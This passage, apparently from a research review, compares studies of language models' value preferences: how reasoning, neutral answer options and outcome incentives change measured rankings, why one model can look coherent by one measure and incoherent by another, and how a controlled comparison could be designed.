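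Four small models all leaned more strongly towards one position when they explained their reasoning before answering. For Llama 3.1 8B, this lean rose from 0.17 to 2.63 in log-odds. The model's choices also became more sensitive to expected return, but the lean still roughly tripled relative to that sensitivity. This doesn't contradict the ladder results for GPT-5.4, because the two studies tested different models and measured different things.

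### Abstract values and concrete dilemmas

A model can rank its values one way when asked about them directly and another way when choosing in realistic situations. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, compared the two rankings for 24 models and 16 values, such as truthfulness, privacy and creativity. They asked the model which of two values it put first, then had it choose between actions in 3,000 dilemmas and worked out a second ranking from those choices. Their score is the rank correlation between the two rankings, so it measures agreement between the methods. Even if the rankings agree, either could be based on cyclic answers.

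In one experiment, the same models were asked about the same values, with and without the option to answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends". For Llama 3.1 405B, the correlation between its answers to abstract questions and its choices in dilemmas was about 0.2 when it had to pick a side in both. It rose to about 0.7 when only the abstract questions allowed a neutral answer. When the dilemmas allowed one too, the correlations for many models fell to around zero or below.

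The format also changed the apparent effect of capability. Across 16 models, the correlation between capability and agreement was −0.2 when both tasks forced a choice, 0.58 when only the abstract questions allowed neutral answers, and −0.04 when both tasks allowed them. Only the 0.58 correlation is statistically significant, so a researcher could conclude from the second format, but not from the other two, that more capable models act more in line with their stated values.

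Mahajan and colleagues argue that neutral answers filter out weak preferences from the abstract ranking. A simple check would be to recompute the correlation from the forced answers, using only the pairs on which the model picked a value when neutral answers were allowed. If the correlation rises just as much, filtering is the explanation. Otherwise, the extra options must also have changed which value the model picked.

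Discarding neutral answers can leave too few comparisons to rank all the values. In the abstract questions, between 48% and 100% of answers were neutral, depending on the model. Sixteen values make 120 pairs, and connecting all the values takes at least 15 comparisons. If a model answers each pair once and is neutral on 90% of them, only 12 comparisons remain. Some values then have no chain of comparisons linking them to the others, so their relative positions depend on the scoring rule.

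Mahajan and colleagues also put a model's own ranking of values into its instructions before giving it the dilemmas. This made a few models more consistent with their rankings, but many became less consistent, including all the Claude models.

### Preferred outcomes as incentives

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* tested whether seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.4 mini, work harder for a reward they want, as people usually do. It first measured each model's preferences among policies and among outcomes in which people or animals are saved. Utilities fitted to these preferences predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average, and between 88.9% and 100% for each combination of model and subject.

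The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations. For each comparison, a model received two prompts that differed only in the outcome a sponsor would fund if the model's work won a competition. One outcome came from the top third of that model's ranking and the other from the bottom third. Three other models judged which piece was better without seeing the outcome.

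| Comparison | Win rate of the first version |
|---|---|
| Preferred outcome against less preferred outcome | 51.2% |
| Instruction to make a strong effort against no such instruction | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no stated outcome | 40.5% |

The confidence interval for preferred outcomes runs from 48.7% to 53.6%, so any average effect was small. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a clear benefit, compared with 25 for the effort instruction. Neither widening the utility gap between the two outcomes nor turning on reasoning for the essays reliably helped. Preferred outcomes also did no better than the ordinary prompt. The effort instruction did beat that prompt, so the models could have written better work and the judges would have noticed.

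One possible explanation is that the models did not believe their writing would affect the outcome. They wrote worse when the outcome was harmful, so the text about consequences had some influence, but training to avoid helping with harm could explain that even if the models did not believe the text. Preferences may also matter more when a model chooses between options than when it has only one task. The paper cites an earlier study in which models' preferences predicted their advice about donations and some of their refusals, but had mixed or no effects on task performance.

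These results do not make the original choices incoherent. A model can have a consistent ranking that predicts nearly all its choices and still not work harder for the outcomes it ranks highest.

### Why one model can look coherent and incoherent

Both the incentive study and *Incoherent Values?* tested GPT-5.4 mini with reasoning off. In the incentive study, its fitted utilities predicted 94.3% of held-out choices. In *Incoherent Values?*, only 54.1% of its curves on the value ladders passed. These results are compatible because each prediction concerns one pair, while a curve passes only if all six steps hold.

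The options also differed. Many outcomes in the incentive study varied in the number of lives saved, from one to 1,000, whereas neighbouring levels of a ladder may differ only between mild happiness and ordinary happiness. The incentive study also checked whether its fitted utilities rose with the number saved from the same group, and the average rank correlation across its seven models was 0.9998. A fitted utility combines comparisons with many other options, so it can rise steadily even if a few of those comparisons go in the wrong direction. The ladder test examines each alternative separately, so a single change in the wrong direction is enough for that alternative's curve to fail.

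The same set of answers can look coherent by one measure and incoherent by another. *Incoherent Values?* used a simple formula based on the level and the fixed alternative to predict held-out answers. Given one answer that favoured the ladder option and one that didn't, the formula assigned the higher probability to the one that did 91.8% of the time on average, compared with 66.4% when the levels were shuffled. Answers from the base version of GLM-4.5 tended to follow the ladder, but not at every step. The levels improved predictions on 99% of ladders, but only 10.1% of curves passed.

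### What a controlled comparison would need

Most of these studies differ in their models, options, prompts and scores all at once, so comparing their headline figures can't isolate the effect of the method. A controlled comparison would keep the model version, the options and the final answer format fixed. It could then separately vary whether the model reasons first and whether it may decline to choose, giving four conditions. With 20 options and five repeats of every pair in each order, the four conditions would take 7,600 questions in total.

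The experimenter should also run one condition twice, because two runs of the same method won't agree perfectly. Suppose the majority choices match on 95% of pairs when the same method is repeated, but on only 85% when immediate answers are compared with answers given after reasoning. About ten percentage points of the disagreement would be due to reasoning. Comparing this figure between pairs the model rates as nearly equal and pairs it rates as far apart would show whether reasoning changes firm preferences or mainly settles near-ties.

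The experimenter needs to compute the same scores for every condition, and to calculate reversal shares only from the pairs the model answered in all four conditions. Ratings can't form cycles, so they need a different test. The experimenter can use them to predict pairwise choices and count the errors.

Behaviour is harder to include, because the quality of an essay is not a choice between two outcomes. An experiment could give the model two tasks and a limited number of words to divide between them, with success on each task funding a different outcome. Running it again with the outcomes swapped would cancel out any preference for one of the tasks. The outcome whose tasks received more words across both runs would win the comparison. Doing this for every pair would produce a preference graph based on behaviour, and its reversal share could be compared with that of the model's stated choices.
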